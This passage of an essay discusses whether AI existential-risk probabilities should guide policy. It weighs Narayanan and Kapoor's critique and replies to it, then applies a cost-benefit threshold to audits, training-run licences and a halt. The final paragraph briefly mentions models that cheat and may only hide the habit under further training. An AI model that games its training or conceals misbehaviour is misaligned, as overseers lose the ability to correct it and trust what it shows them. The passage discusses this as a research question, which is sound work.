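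Few experts on AI risk are clearly either technical specialists or generalists. A company's staff know things that outsiders don't, but they may be poor judges of their own employer. Superforecasters are good at judging evidence on short-range questions, but may know little of what matters about how models are trained. When a newcomer can't find one person with both strengths, she can ask an engineer what the evidence is and a forecaster how much it should change her mind.

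### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think governments shouldn't use such probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they compare AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. They call the AI estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because there is neither a long series of past cases nor a reliable theory to base them on.

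They also argue that nobody can identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster may overstate the probability of a rare catastrophe by a factor of 10,000, yet it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using the Brier score, that the other is better.

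Their strongest point is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a stranger's guess isn't one, even if stating it as a percentage makes it look like more than a guess. They mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%, which they consider about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

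Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because people can check whose forecasts come true. The reply is convincing for forecasts about the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also accept, but it doesn't answer their point about rare catastrophes.

A better reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Doing nothing about a danger is also a choice, and governments have to make it using whatever rough estimates there are. An official who refuses to estimate AI risk and leaves the rules unchanged has acted as if the risk were small.

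Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader, Aryeh Englander, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. He added that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

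I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should justify a law by citing someone's 10% estimate of the risk. An official can still use a rough number privately to see which disagreements matter for a decision. It is better to also record how much evidence the number is based on. Lohn shows that an estimate of 25% could come from an expert who has strong evidence and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, or from one who knows almost nothing either way. He suggests also asking each expert how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

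### When a rough estimate is enough

A precaution is worth taking if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* the loss the catastrophe would cause and *C* the cost of the precaution, this condition is met when *p* is greater than *C*/(*rL*).

Suppose an official values the loss at $10 trillion and is considering three measures.

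| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | $0.2 billion | 1% | 0.2% |
| Licences for large training runs | $50 billion | 10% | 5% |
| A two-year halt | $1 trillion | 20% | 50% |

If the plausible range for the risk is 0.5% to 28%, the official should require audits and reject the halt wherever in that range the true figure lies. A more exact estimate would help only with the decision about licences.

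The official's other assumptions may matter more than the probability. If the loss is ten times as large, all three thresholds fall by a factor of ten. The licences are then worth having across the whole range, and the halt becomes the difficult decision. The official can decide how much to value human survival without knowing about machine learning, but whether a measure removes any risk is partly a technical question. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about restrictions, *r* could be negative for the licences and the halt, in which case no probability would justify them.

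For the licences, the official can look for the link that matters most by changing one at a time.

| Link | Plausible range | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.7–0.9 | 5.9%–7.6% |
| Training | 0.1–0.7 | 1.7%–11.8% |
| Caution | 0.6–0.8 | 5.8%–7.7% |
| Correction | 0.4–0.8 | 4.5%–9.0% |
| Harm | 0.3–0.7 | 4.0%–9.4% |

Learning more about capability or caution alone wouldn't change the decision, because the risk stays above 5% throughout both ranges. Training has the largest effect. Suppose its true value is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, and an experiment could show which. Without the experiment, the official would act on the average risk, 6.7%, and introduce the licences. Half the time, the licences would cost $33 billion more than they saved, so the experiment is worth up to about $17 billion.

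No single experiment would settle the training link, but some would change estimates of it more than others. The official can ask one worried and one unworried researcher which result, available within a year, would most change their estimate. They might name a test of whether further training removes a model's habit of cheating or only hides it. If both name the same experiment but expect different results, its outcome is the next technical fact for the official to learn.
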